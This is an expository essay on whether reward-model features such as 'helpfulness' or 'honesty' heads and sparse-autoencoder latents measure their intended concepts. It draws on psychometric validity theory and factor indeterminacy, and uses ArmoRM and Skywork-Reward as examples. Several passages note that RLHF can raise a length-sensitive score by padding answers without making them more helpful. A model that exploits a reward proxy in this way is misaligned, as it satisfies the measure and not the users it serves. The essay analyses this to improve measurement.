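# Validating that learned reward features measure the concepts humans intend

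## Reward models, learned features and what it means to measure a concept

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers train it on human judgements, then use it in place of human judges because people cannot rate every answer a language model writes during training. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model therefore comes to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, good or bad.

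Researchers have looked inside reward models and labeled what they found with names such as "helpfulness", "honesty" and "safety". Each label is a claim that something inside the model measures that concept. If a number inside the model measures honesty, it should rise when a response becomes more honest and stay the same when the response only becomes longer or more polished. Psychologists have long argued about claims of this type, because intelligence and anxiety can't be measured directly either. They say such a claim needs *construct validity*.

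### Learning a score from pairs

The raw material is comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

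When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 0.73, and a lead of three raises it to 0.95. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it, and a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another response's score.

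Most reward models started out as language models. A language model reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and turns them layer by layer into long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Ordinarily the last hidden state goes to a layer that predicts the next token. In a reward model a much smaller layer, the reward head, takes its place:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the final token of the response, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 entries. In *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, Nadaf (2026) treats w as the natural axis for every question about such a model, because a change in h affects the score only through its component along w.

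What training does to w is easy to write down. For a single pair, one step moves w in the direction

(1 − p) · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where p is the probability the model already gave to the annotator's choice. So w moves towards whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, and the pairs that the model got wrong count most. If annotators tend to prefer the longer response, and h carries information about length, then w picks up a length component. It does so whether the annotators liked the length or liked the content that came with it. The concept "helpful" appears nowhere in the formula.

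### One score and nineteen

Two openly available reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, sit at opposite ends of the range of designs, and both make good specimens.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe the plainer model in *Skywork-Reward*. It has a single head that outputs a single score, with no named parts. They trained it on about 80,000 preference pairs and found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss did better than the several alternatives they tried. In October 2024 the two Skywork models ranked first and seventh on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. A successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, came out in July 2025.

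Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* to let people see why a reward model prefers a response. They took a Llama-3 8B model that others had already trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, froze all its layers, and fitted 19 linear heads on top by ordinary regression. Each head is named after the kind of rating it predicts. The ratings come from existing datasets, for example helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from one, truthfulness and honesty from another, and a yes-or-no safety label from a third. A small gating network then reads the prompt alone and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one, so safety can count for a lot on a dangerous prompt and for little on a maths problem.

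There was a snag. Most of the 19 heads correlated strongly with the verbosity head. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting from each head's score rᵢ some multiple λᵢ of the verbosity score, choosing λᵢ so that the adjusted score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset. With gᵢ(x) for the gating weights, the final reward is

R = Σ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity)

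The correction is sensible, but zero correlation on one dataset does not guarantee zero correlation on other text, and the formula subtracts a predicted verbosity rating, which is not quite the same as length. Each rᵢ is linear in h, so for a fixed prompt R still has the form w·h + b, but the formula makes w change from prompt to prompt. When an analysis of the model's internals needs a single direction, Nadaf's library uses the average of the 19 directions.

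ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model whose layers it reuses. This gain is good evidence that the combined score ranks pairs better, but hardly any evidence that the "honesty" head measures honesty.

The two reward models are also less independent than they look. Of the 81,973 training pairs that Liu and colleagues list for Skywork-Reward, 59,539 (about 73 per cent) were labelled by ArmoRM, which scored five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the "chosen" one and the lowest became the "rejected" one. Humans labelled about 17 per cent of the pairs. Some of the agreement between Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM therefore comes from training Skywork-Reward on ArmoRM's labels.

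### Where the names come from

An attribute head, such as ArmoRM's "honesty", takes its name from a column heading in a table of ratings. How well the name describes what the head measures depends on who gave the ratings and what instructions they had. ArmoRM, for example, has two heads for helpfulness, one trained on ratings from 200 annotators in the United States and the other on ratings from GPT-4, a language model. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the judges and the rubrics differed, but this doesn't establish which head, if either, measures helpfulness.

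A linear probe uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. A researcher collects texts labeled, for example, honest or dishonest, records the model's hidden states on them, and fits a linear readout that predicts the label. The probe is not part of the model, and the reward does not depend on it. ArmoRM's heads are linear probes on a frozen model, and Wang and colleagues describe them that way. They differ from an ordinary probe only in that their outputs are used to compute the reward.

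With a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the order reverses: the feature comes first and the name later. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. No labels go in. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ, which is zero for most latents on any given text. With a constant vector c, the reconstruction is

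h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ + c

and putting this into the reward head gives

r ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + (w·c + b)

The reward becomes a constant plus a sum with one term per active latent. In an invented example, a response has three active latents with activations 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and the products of their directions with w are 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1. The terms are then +0.6, −0.2 and +0.1, so the reward is 0.5 plus the constant. Computing w·dᵢ requires no text, so anyone with the two sets of weights can rank every latent by how much the head rewards it.

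The formula is approximate. If e is the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the formula's result is off by exactly w·e. SAE training keeps e small overall but does not take w into account, so a small e that points along w can shift the score more than a large one that does not. The formula also holds only for an SAE on the hidden state that the head takes as input. If the SAE is on an earlier layer, later layers transform that layer's hidden state before w is applied.

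Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided both problems by building the SAE into the reward model. They cut off a Llama-3 model at half its depth, attached an SAE's encoder there, and trained a head on the latent activations, so the reward is by construction a weighted sum of those activations. For the 8B model, their settings imply a dictionary of 65,536 latents with 192 active at a time. That is too many to interpret by hand, so they had GPT-4o describe each latent from the passages that activated it.

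The breakdown of the reward into contributions from each latent is exact, but the latents' labels are a language model's guesses. It labelled one latent "Calculations and programming". Two of the three passages printed as evidence end in a boxed final answer to a maths problem, and "a final answer in the standard format" would describe those two just as well. Training against a reward model that rewards calculation is rather different from training against one that rewards boxed answers.

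### Constructs, reliability and validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The idea extends fairly easily to helpfulness, which is an attribute of responses rather than people. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) applies the same principles to scores for objects, and gives the quality of artistic products as an example.

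A maths exam made up of long word problems is meant to measure mathematical knowledge, which is the construct. Reliability is how far a measurement repeats when nothing relevant has changed, so a pupil who sits a similar exam next week should get about the same mark. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the mark as a measure of mathematical knowledge. A pupil who knows the algebra but struggles with the English will do badly both weeks, so their mark is reliable but misleading. Messick calls this problem construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that something other than the construct affects the score. An exam can also cover too little of the construct, for instance only fractions, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation.

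A "helpfulness" feature that actually tracks length can still be reliable. The reward model will give nearly the same score if it sees the same response twice, but this literal kind of reliability is uninformative. A better test would be to retrain the model, or to reword the response without changing what it offers the user. The feature could pass those checks too while measuring only length.

A correlation with length does not necessarily count against a helpfulness feature, because longer answers often do contain more help. Messick warns that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue", and someone has to specify how closely real helpfulness should correlate with length before the observed correlation can count for or against the feature. If helpfulness is defined as independent of length, a calculation from Cronbach and Meehl applies. In their example, a test of creativity,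 defined as independent of knowledge, correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. By the same reasoning, if a helpfulness head correlated 0.7 with length, about half its reliable variance would be irrelevant to helpfulness.

### Three accounts of what validity is

Psychologists disagree about what it means to measure the intended concept, and the disagreement affects which experiments on a reward feature are worth running.

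For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network, which links constructs to one another and, at enough points, to things people can observe. A test measures the construct if its scores behave as the network predicts. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, so it might measure anxiety or academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results suggest that it measures anxiety rather than ambition.

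To validate a helpfulness feature in this way, a researcher would first have to write down the network of relations they expect helpfulness to have. Helpfulness should go up when a response fixes an error in the user's code, go down when it answers a different question, predict whether users come back with the same problem, and have little to do with flattery. The researcher would then check whether the feature shows all of these relations. Human ratings are one source of evidence among several, and the others can outweigh them. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and which later replaced that sense as the standard. A reward feature could in principle replace annotators' judgments in the same way, but it would first need a good deal of other evidence.

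A weakness of nomological networks is that a failed prediction does not show whether the theory or the measure is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that ArmoRM often rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from its 70-billion-parameter relatives. They attributed this to a likely rating bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores. This correction assumed that bigger models answer better and treated the reward model as faulty. They may well have been right, but they could instead have trusted the scores and questioned the assumption. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists have quantified construct validity with these networks, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes replacing nomological networks with pragmatic theories that researchers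 judge by how well they explain.

Messick puts validity somewhere else. In a 1989 definition that Messick's 1995 article restates, validity is an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people make of a score and the actions they take on it. A test as such is neither valid nor invalid. Messick lists six aspects of evidence:

- content: whether the tasks cover the construct
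- substantive: whether the processes behind the responses are the right ones
- structural: whether the scoring rule matches how the construct is put together
- generalizability: whether score meaning carries over to other groups and settings, which is where measurement invariance comes in
- external: whether scores relate as they should to other measures, for which the standard tool is the multitrait-multimethod matrix
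- consequential: what happens when people use the scores

The structural aspect of validity raises some concern about ArmoRM, and Messick's emphasis on use raises a greater one. A weighted sum lets a strong score on one attribute make up for a weak score on another, so a very coherent response can regain points it lost for being false. Regression can't settle whether helpfulness works that way. As for use, Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on ranking pairs, but others used it to label training data, and RLHF would use it as a target to maximise. On Messick's account, each of these uses needs its own evidence.

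In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity on this account. They argue that validation research should study how the attribute produces the score.

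A reward feature might fail the existence condition, which requires a single attribute for the feature to measure. "Helpfulness" might be one attribute, or it might be a loose word for whatever is good about code, condolences and recipes, in which case no single attribute could cause the feature to vary. Statistical modelling of the scores will not settle this, because even a fully specified model does not uniquely determine the values of its hidden factor, a problem psychometricians call factor indeterminacy. The causal condition is easier to test. A researcher can rewrite a response to be more helpful at the same length and check whether the feature's value changes, whereas a psychologist has less control over a person's anxiety.

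A feature measures helpfulness when the response's helpfulness causally affects the feature. This link is easy to confuse with the feature's own causal effect on the reward. A probe may track helpfulness well but have no effect on the reward, and a latent may strongly increase the reward while tracking boxed answers rather than helpfulness.

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, raises a separate problem for the causal account, which is how much an attribute must affect the score for a test to be valid. If all variations in the attribute must change the score, and nothing else may, then no test in the human sciences is valid. If it is enough that some variations have some effect, almost any test is valid. Intelligence has some influence on income, and income on leisure travel, so a travel survey would be a valid intelligence test. Borsboom and colleagues can reply that the survey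 is valid but very poor, since validity and quality are separate matters. Larroulet Philippi answers that people call a test valid to certify it for use, and that this certification helps nobody if a valid test can still be very poor.

Larroulet Philippi's own view is that validity depends on the purpose of the measurement, and the supporting example applies to reward models almost unchanged. A standard depression questionnaire has 17 items, some of them about sleep. It may work well enough for comparing rates of depression in two regions, but it can badly mislead in a drug trial, because a sleeping pill improves the sleep items, and so the total, without treating the depression. Similarly, a helpfulness score that is sensitive to length may be good enough to compare two existing chatbots whose answers are about equally long. It can mislead in RLHF, where the training algorithm searches for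 any change that raises the score, because padding the answers can raise it without making them more helpful.

The causal account seems to me right only up to a point. Helpfulness must cause the feature, and a feature it doesn't cause should be called something else. But if developers intend to optimise a score, judging its validity also requires considering that purpose, and on this point I find Messick and Larroulet Philippi more convincing.

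### From psychology to machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) did much to bring these ideas into machine learning with *Measurement and Fairness*, which appeared at a conference on algorithmic fairness in 2021. They argue that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its operationalization, the concrete quantity that stands in for it. Their best-known example is software that picks patients for extra medical care. The programs were meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but many predicted future costs instead. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had worse access to care. In one such system, which Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black.

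Jacobs and Wallach separate validity from accuracy on held-out data, the test computer scientists usually rely on, because a model can predict costs very well without measuring the concept that costs are meant to represent. Similarly, 95 per cent accuracy on held-out honesty labels shows that a probe can predict the labels, but not that it measures honesty.

Jacobs and Wallach offer test-retest reliability and seven aspects of construct validity instead of a single accuracy figure. Reliability can fail badly, as when one experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the next year. The seven aspects are face validity (whether the scores look plausible), content validity, convergent validity (agreement with other measures of the same construct), discriminant validity (separation from measures of different constructs), predictive validity, hypothesis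 validity (whether the scores support what people already have reason to believe about the construct) and consequential validity. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure gives "a false sense of security", as when two crime-risk scores agree because both count arrests as crimes. Agreement between Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM has much the same problem because they share labels.

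Others soon adopted the scheme. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) used the seven aspects to examine a measure of how far search rankings convey gender stereotypes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applied the framework to language models that judge other models' output, a task close to a reward model's. Researchers have used it most to study benchmarks, and several position papers in that area explicitly call for construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) fitted statistical models to a large set of benchmark results and found that the "capabilities" earlier methods extract from such data are often proxies for model size.

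## What mathematics shows data cannot settle about a hidden factor

Before testing a construct, psychologists often represent it mathematically as a common factor, a hidden variable that accounts for the correlations among a set of observed scores. Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, explains the idea with house fires. The more fire trucks a town sends, the more damage the fire tends to do, because bigger fires bring out more trucks and also destroy more. Among fires of the same size the correlation disappears, so the size of the fire is the common factor. Similarly, if several raters' scores for a chatbot's answers rise and fall together, a researcher may suppose that one hidden quality, helpfulness, explains the correlation.

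Researchers have to infer helpfulness from its effects because they cannot measure it directly as an investigator can measure a fire. The mathematics of the factor model sets exact limits on this inference, and some of those limits hold no matter how much data researchers collect.

The model is

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is a list of p observed scores (not the prompt, which the reward formulas also call x), and ξ is a list of m hidden factors. Λ is a table of loadings, with a row for each score and a column for each factor, and ε is the part of each score that the factors do not explain. Every score and factor has mean 0 and variance 1. The errors in ε have no correlation with the factors or, in the basic version, with one another. If the factors are also uncorrelated, the model implies that the table of correlations among the scores is

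Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ holds the variances of the errors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With a single factor, the correlation between two scores is simply the product of their loadings. Two ratings that each load 0.6 on helpfulness correlate 0.36.

The analyst tries to infer Λ and Ψ from Σ. This fails when there are too few scores. For example, a correlation of 0.36 between two ratings fits loadings of 0.6 and 0.6 as well as it fits 0.9 and 0.4. A third rating that loads on the same factor removes the ambiguity. From here on, suppose the analyst has plenty of scores, knows the number of factors and knows Σ exactly. Two problems remain, and textbooks often treat them as one.

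### Rotating the axes

Let R be a rotation, which means that RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

Λξ = (ΛR)(Rᵀξ)

so a model with loadings ΛR and factors Rᵀξ produces exactly the same scores. The correlations do not change either, because (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. This is rotational indeterminacy.

In an invented example, three people rate answers for accuracy and three others rate them for politeness. The accuracy ratings load 0.8 on one factor and 0 on the other, and the politeness ratings do the reverse. Two accuracy ratings therefore correlate at 0.64, and accuracy ratings are uncorrelated with politeness ratings. If both axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each accuracy rating loads 0.57 on the first new factor and −0.57 on the second, while each politeness rating loads 0.57 on both. The correlations stay the same, at 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 between two accuracy ratings and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 between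 an accuracy and a politeness rating. An analyst who started with the rotated factors would probably name them "overall quality" and "politeness at the expense of accuracy", and could not discover that these names were wrong by collecting more ratings from the same six people.

The freedom is even larger when factors may correlate, as honesty and helpfulness presumably do. Any invertible matrix can then replace R, with its inverse applied to the factors. An invertible matrix for K factors has K² free entries, so an analyst needs at least K² constraints, or 25 for five factors, as Cui and Xu (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*. The order and signs of the factors remain arbitrary even then, but this does no harm.

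The constraints have to come from assumptions about the world. Thurstone, one of the founders of factor analysis, chose the rotation that puts most loadings near zero, a pattern known as simple structure. Steiger remarks that once computers made such rotations easy, people largely stopped asking why they should expect simple structure. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) describes a more precise version of the assumption, in which every factor has at least two "anchor features", observed variables that depend on that factor and no other. The accuracy ratings in the example are anchors if the raters ignore politeness, but not if they give courteous answers the benefit of the doubt.

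Another remedy uses the shape of the factors' distribution. A cloud of points with independent normal coordinates is round, so it looks the same from every angle. With independent uniform coordinates the cloud is square, and its sides show where the axes lie. In a linear model, the axes can therefore be identified if the factors are independent and non-normal. This works well for separating several speakers' voices in a recording. It's less promising for honesty and helpfulness, which may not be independent of each other.

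### Building a rival factor

Suppose the axes are settled and the analyst knows all the parameters of a model with one factor and five ratings, each with a loading of 0.6. Each answer's five known ratings give five equations, which can't determine its six unknowns (the factor and five errors). Rating another thousand answers doesn't help, because each one adds six more unknowns and only five equations. This is called factor indeterminacy, and Steiger stresses that it is not a sampling problem.

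How much freedom does the analyst have? Let ξ̂ be the best linear predictor of the factor, which is a weighted sum of the ratings, and let ρ be its correlation with the factor. The predictor has variance ρ², so it varies less than the factor, whose variance is 1. In 1955 the psychometrician Louis Guttman made up the difference with an arbitrary component:

ξ′ = ξ̂ + √(1 − ρ²) · s

Here s is any variable with mean 0 and variance 1 that is unrelated to the ratings, such as the output of a random-number generator.

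The constructed ξ′ passes every test the model sets:

- Its variance is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, as it should be.
- Its covariance with the ratings is Λ. The predictor already has that covariance with them, and s adds nothing.
- If one defines new errors as ε′ = x − Λξ′, their covariance with ξ′ is Λ − Λ = 0, and their own covariance table is Σ − ΛΛᵀ = Ψ.

So ξ′ is a valid common factor of the five ratings, although part of it came from a random-number generator. Reversing the sign of s gives another valid factor, ξ″ = ξ̂ − √(1 − ρ²) · s. The correlation between the two is

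ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

The correlation between two valid factors with arbitrary components s₁ and s₂ is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) · corr(s₁, s₂), which is lowest when s₁ and s₂ are exact opposites.

When ρ² is 0.5, the minimum correlation is 0. The predictor then correlates 0.71 with the factor, which most psychologists would consider strong, and yet two variables with nothing in common can both be "the" factor. Below 0.5 they can even point in opposite directions. For p scores with the same loading λ, the formula is ρ² = pλ² / (pλ² + 1 − λ²), which gives these values:

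| Loading of each score | Number of scores | ρ² | Minimum correlation between valid factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

With equal loadings, ρ² is also the reliability of the plain sum of the scores. Psychologists commonly accept a reliability of about 0.7 for research purposes, and at 0.7 the correlation between two valid factors can be as low as 0.4. Raising that minimum correlation to 0.99 would take about 354 ratings with loadings of 0.6.

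The arbitrary component matters most when a researcher asks how the factor relates to something outside the ratings. Suppose the length of an answer has no correlation with any of the five ratings. Length, once rescaled, can then serve as s. The resulting factor correlates 0.51 with length, and the factor built with −s instead correlates −0.51. Both account for the ratings perfectly. A researcher therefore can't use the factor model to determine whether the helpfulness behind the ratings is distinct from length, which is a question of discriminant validity, even though every rating is uncorrelated with length.

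### From Wilson to Peeters

Charles Spearman used correlations between school and ability tests to argue for a general intelligence factor, g, and set out the theory in *The Abilities of Man* in 1927. Edwin Wilson reviewed the book the next year and pointed out that many different constructed variables could serve as g. If two pupils get identical marks on every test, one version of g can rank the first pupil higher and another version the second, and Spearman's theory gives no reason to choose between them. Wilson tried to explain the problem to Spearman in person, without success, and continued to raise it in letters and papers for over a decade.

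*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces what came next. In the 1930s Piaggio split g into a part that the tests determine and a part that they do not, and showed that the second part vanishes as the number of tests goes to infinity. Guttman extended the construction to several correlated factors and supplied the minimum correlation as an index of indeterminacy. Interest then came and went until the 1980s, when Bartholomew argued that there was no paradox. He treated the factor as a random variable that, given the scores, has a probability distribution with mean ξ̂ and variance 1 − ρ². On this view, indeterminacy is the width of that distribution, and analysts should report it. With five ratings loading 0.6, an answer whose predicted helpfulness is 1.0 has a 95 per cent interval for helpfulness from about 0 to about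 2.

Maraun replied in 1996 that this changes the subject. He argued that the only criterion for being a common factor of these scores is satisfying the model's equations, and infinitely many variables do. Bartholomew's assumption that there is just one factor, whose value is uncertain, comes from outside the model. Several psychometricians objected. One argued that if indeterminacy disqualifies the factor model, it also disqualifies nearly all the technology of psychological measurement, including item response theory, which testing organisations use to score exams. That critic's solution is to treat a test as a sample from a defined domain of behaviour. The factor is then what measuring the whole domain would show, and by Piaggio's result a large enough domain determines it completely.

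Steiger had already criticised this defence as circular. It assumes that tests nobody has written yet will fit the same factors as the existing tests, and Steiger thinks they almost certainly won't. Adding new tests usually changes the factors. On this account, indeterminacy disappears only under an unrealistic assumption about future tests.

If helpfulness is a real attribute that causes the ratings, as the causal account of validity from Borsboom and colleagues requires, then one of the rival factors is the true one, and Bartholomew's interval fairly describes how little we can learn about it from the ratings. Maraun's description is better if "helpfulness" is only a name for whatever makes ratings agree, because then there is no true factor to be uncertain about. We cannot tell from the equations which is the case, since the factor model can fit well either way.

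Peeters proved the most general version of Piaggio's result. Indeterminacy, however it has been defined, vanishes if and only if the number of observed variables grows without bound. The theorem assumes that the number of factors stays finite, that the number of variables loading on each factor grows in proportion to the total, and that the non-zero loadings do not approach zero relative to the errors. Individual loadings may be weak so long as there are enough of them. In the limit, all of Guttman's rival versions of the factor converge to the predictor ξ̂.

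Peeters disagrees with Bartholomew about the finite case, arguing that the most plausible candidate, ξ̂, has too small a variance to be the factor the model describes. Peeters also suggests that the model may be unsuited to traditional surveys with a few dozen questions, and better suited to data with thousands of variables, such as images or measurements from remote sensing.

The theorem is an advance in specifying how much evidence would be enough, but it doesn't answer Steiger, because it assumes that each new variable obeys the same model as the old ones. A thousand automatic helpfulness ratings that all give higher scores to answers with bullet points would determine a factor almost perfectly, but that factor would partly measure the use of bullet points. Peeters recognizes this kind of danger and warns that factor analysis of an arbitrary collection of items will not discover usable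 factors, and that naming a factor neither explains it nor shows that it exists.

### What carries over to reward features

Unlike a common factor, a feature inside a reward model can be computed by anyone with the weights. The reward head's score, a probe's output and an SAE latent's activation are all functions of the hidden state. Steiger calls a weighted sum of observed variables a component, and components have no arbitrary part. An SAE latent's activation also passes through a simple non-linear step, but it has no arbitrary part either. Two researchers who run the same SAE on the same response will get the same activation, so nothing in it corresponds to Guttman's s.

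Factor indeterminacy affects the inference from a reward feature to the concept, not the value of the feature itself. If helpfulness is a hidden factor behind five ratings with loadings of 0.6, a feature based on those ratings can do no better than match the estimate ξ̂. Such a feature correlates 0.86 with each of the rival factors, including the one that contains length and the one that contains the opposite of length.

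The problem returns in full if a researcher fits a factor model to the outputs of reward models, for example by scoring a set of responses with five of them, extracting the common factor and calling it helpfulness. With only five scores per response, quite different factors could fit the scores equally well. Worse, the factor model assumes that the reward models' errors are unrelated, but Skywork-Reward was trained largely on ArmoRM's labels, so a factor common to the two may partly reflect ArmoRM's biases.

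Labels fix the axes of probes and attribute heads, because rotating them would make the predictions worse. An SAE has no labels, and its reconstruction, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + c, has the same form as the factor model, with the directions dᵢ as loadings and the activations fᵢ as factors. One could therefore mix the directions, apply the inverse mixing to the activations, and reconstruct every hidden state equally well.

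Sparsity prevents this. Suppose that only one of two latents with perpendicular directions is active, with an activation of 2. After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the same hidden state needs activations of 1.41 and −1.41. The original axes are clearly favored, because most SAEs do not allow negative activations, and many also have a penalty proportional to the total size of the activations, which would rise from 2 to 2.83.

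However, sparsity does not always favour the axes a person would choose. If accuracy and courtesy are represented by perpendicular directions of length 1, a response that is both accurate and courteous has an activation of 1 on each, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same hidden state with an activation of 1.41. If accurate answers in the training data are usually courteous as well, the SAE reduces total activation considerably by giving the combination its own latent, and a large dictionary still has room for the less common cases of accuracy or courtesy alone.

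This changes the apparent reasons for the reward. If the reward head's product w·dᵢ is 0.3 for accuracy and 0.1 for courtesy, separate latents add those amounts to the reward individually, while the combined latent adds 0.4. If someone labels the combined latent "courtesy" after looking at the passages that activate it, courtesy will seem to add four times as much to the reward as it does. The total reward is the same under both dictionaries, so checking that the parts add up would not expose the error.

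Peeters's theorem doesn't apply to the SAE that Zhang and colleagues built into a reward model. The theorem assumes fewer than half as many factors as observed variables, which means fewer than 2,048 factors for a hidden state with 4,096 entries. This SAE has 65,536 latents. Ignoring sparsity, there would be at least 61,440 independent ways to change the latent activations without changing the reconstruction.

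The classical results about zeros in the loading table also don't transfer to SAEs. In the conditions of Cui and Xu, and in the anchor features that Moran and Aragam describe, a zero means that a factor has no effect on some observed variable. An SAE direction normally affects all 4,096 entries of the hidden state, while the activations are mostly zero. The two kinds of sparsity can even have opposite effects. Peeters notes that sparse loadings make the values of factors less determinate.

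Sparse activations can be uniquely determined by the hidden state, even with a huge dictionary. The SAE of Zhang and colleagues uses 192 latents at a time. If two different sets of activations, each with at most 192 latents, gave the same hidden state, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 384 directions that adds up to zero. If every group of 384 directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, which is quite possible in 4,096 dimensions, no such combination exists, so the two sets must be identical.

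This argument assumes exact reconstruction, which SAEs do not achieve, and it takes the dictionary as given. Mathematicians have extended it to the dictionary itself, but only for data that are sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions. It is still an open empirical question whether a language model's hidden states have this structure. SAEs trained from different random starting points learn partly different dictionaries.

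### Disentanglement without labels

The rotation problem also arises in machine learning. In the 2010s many researchers tried to train networks on unlabelled images so that each hidden variable would correspond to one property of the scene, such as an object's colour or position. They called this disentanglement and usually pursued it by pushing the hidden variables towards statistical independence. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that independence alone cannot guarantee disentanglement.

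Let z be a list of two or more independent hidden variables, and let a network turn z into an image. By the theorem, infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z while making every entry of f(z) depend on every entry of z. If the variables are normal, f can be a rotation. For other distributions, f can stretch each variable until it is normal, rotate the result, and then undo the stretching. A second network that undoes f and then applies the original network will turn f(z) into the same images with the same frequencies. If colour and position are separate entries of z, they are mixed together in f(z), and nobody can tell from the images whether z or f(z) produced them.

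This is consistent with the result about square clouds, where non-normal independent factors had identifiable axes, because the factor model there is linear. A linear model can't absorb the stretching, so mixing the factors would be detectable in the data. A flexible network can absorb it, which makes the mixing undetectable. The theorem doesn't apply directly to SAEs, because an SAE's decoder is linear and its latents are not independent. But it does show that an unsupervised method won't find human concepts on its own just by being powerful enough.

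Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 image models, none of them connected to rewards. How well a model separated the properties depended more on the random seed and training settings than on the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Moran and Aragam think the way forward is to restrict the form of the model or to collect richer data from different environments, for example through experiments that switch off a known gene in a cell. For a reward model, the equivalent would be pairs of responses that differ in one known respect.

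### What preferences leave open

Reward models add an ambiguity that comes from the training data and has nothing to do with hidden factors. Let x stand for the prompt again and y for the response. Since only score differences count in the Bradley-Terry formula, and annotators compare responses to the same prompt, one can replace r(x, y) with

r(x, y) + c(x)

where c is any function of the prompt whatsoever. The extra term cancels in every comparison, so both versions fit the preferences equally well. If two answers to a medical question score 5 and 3, and two answers to a cooking question score 1 and −1, a model that gave all four answers scores of 1 or −1 would predict the same choices. Unlimited preference data would not favour either model.

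Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out ambiguities of this kind for a range of data sources, including comparisons. Their general point is that an ambiguity does no harm if it makes no difference to the use that somebody has in mind. By that standard the shift c(x) is harmless in RLHF, at least in theory. The usual objective rewards a high score and penalises distance from the original language model, and its ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to

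π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same number, which drops out when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

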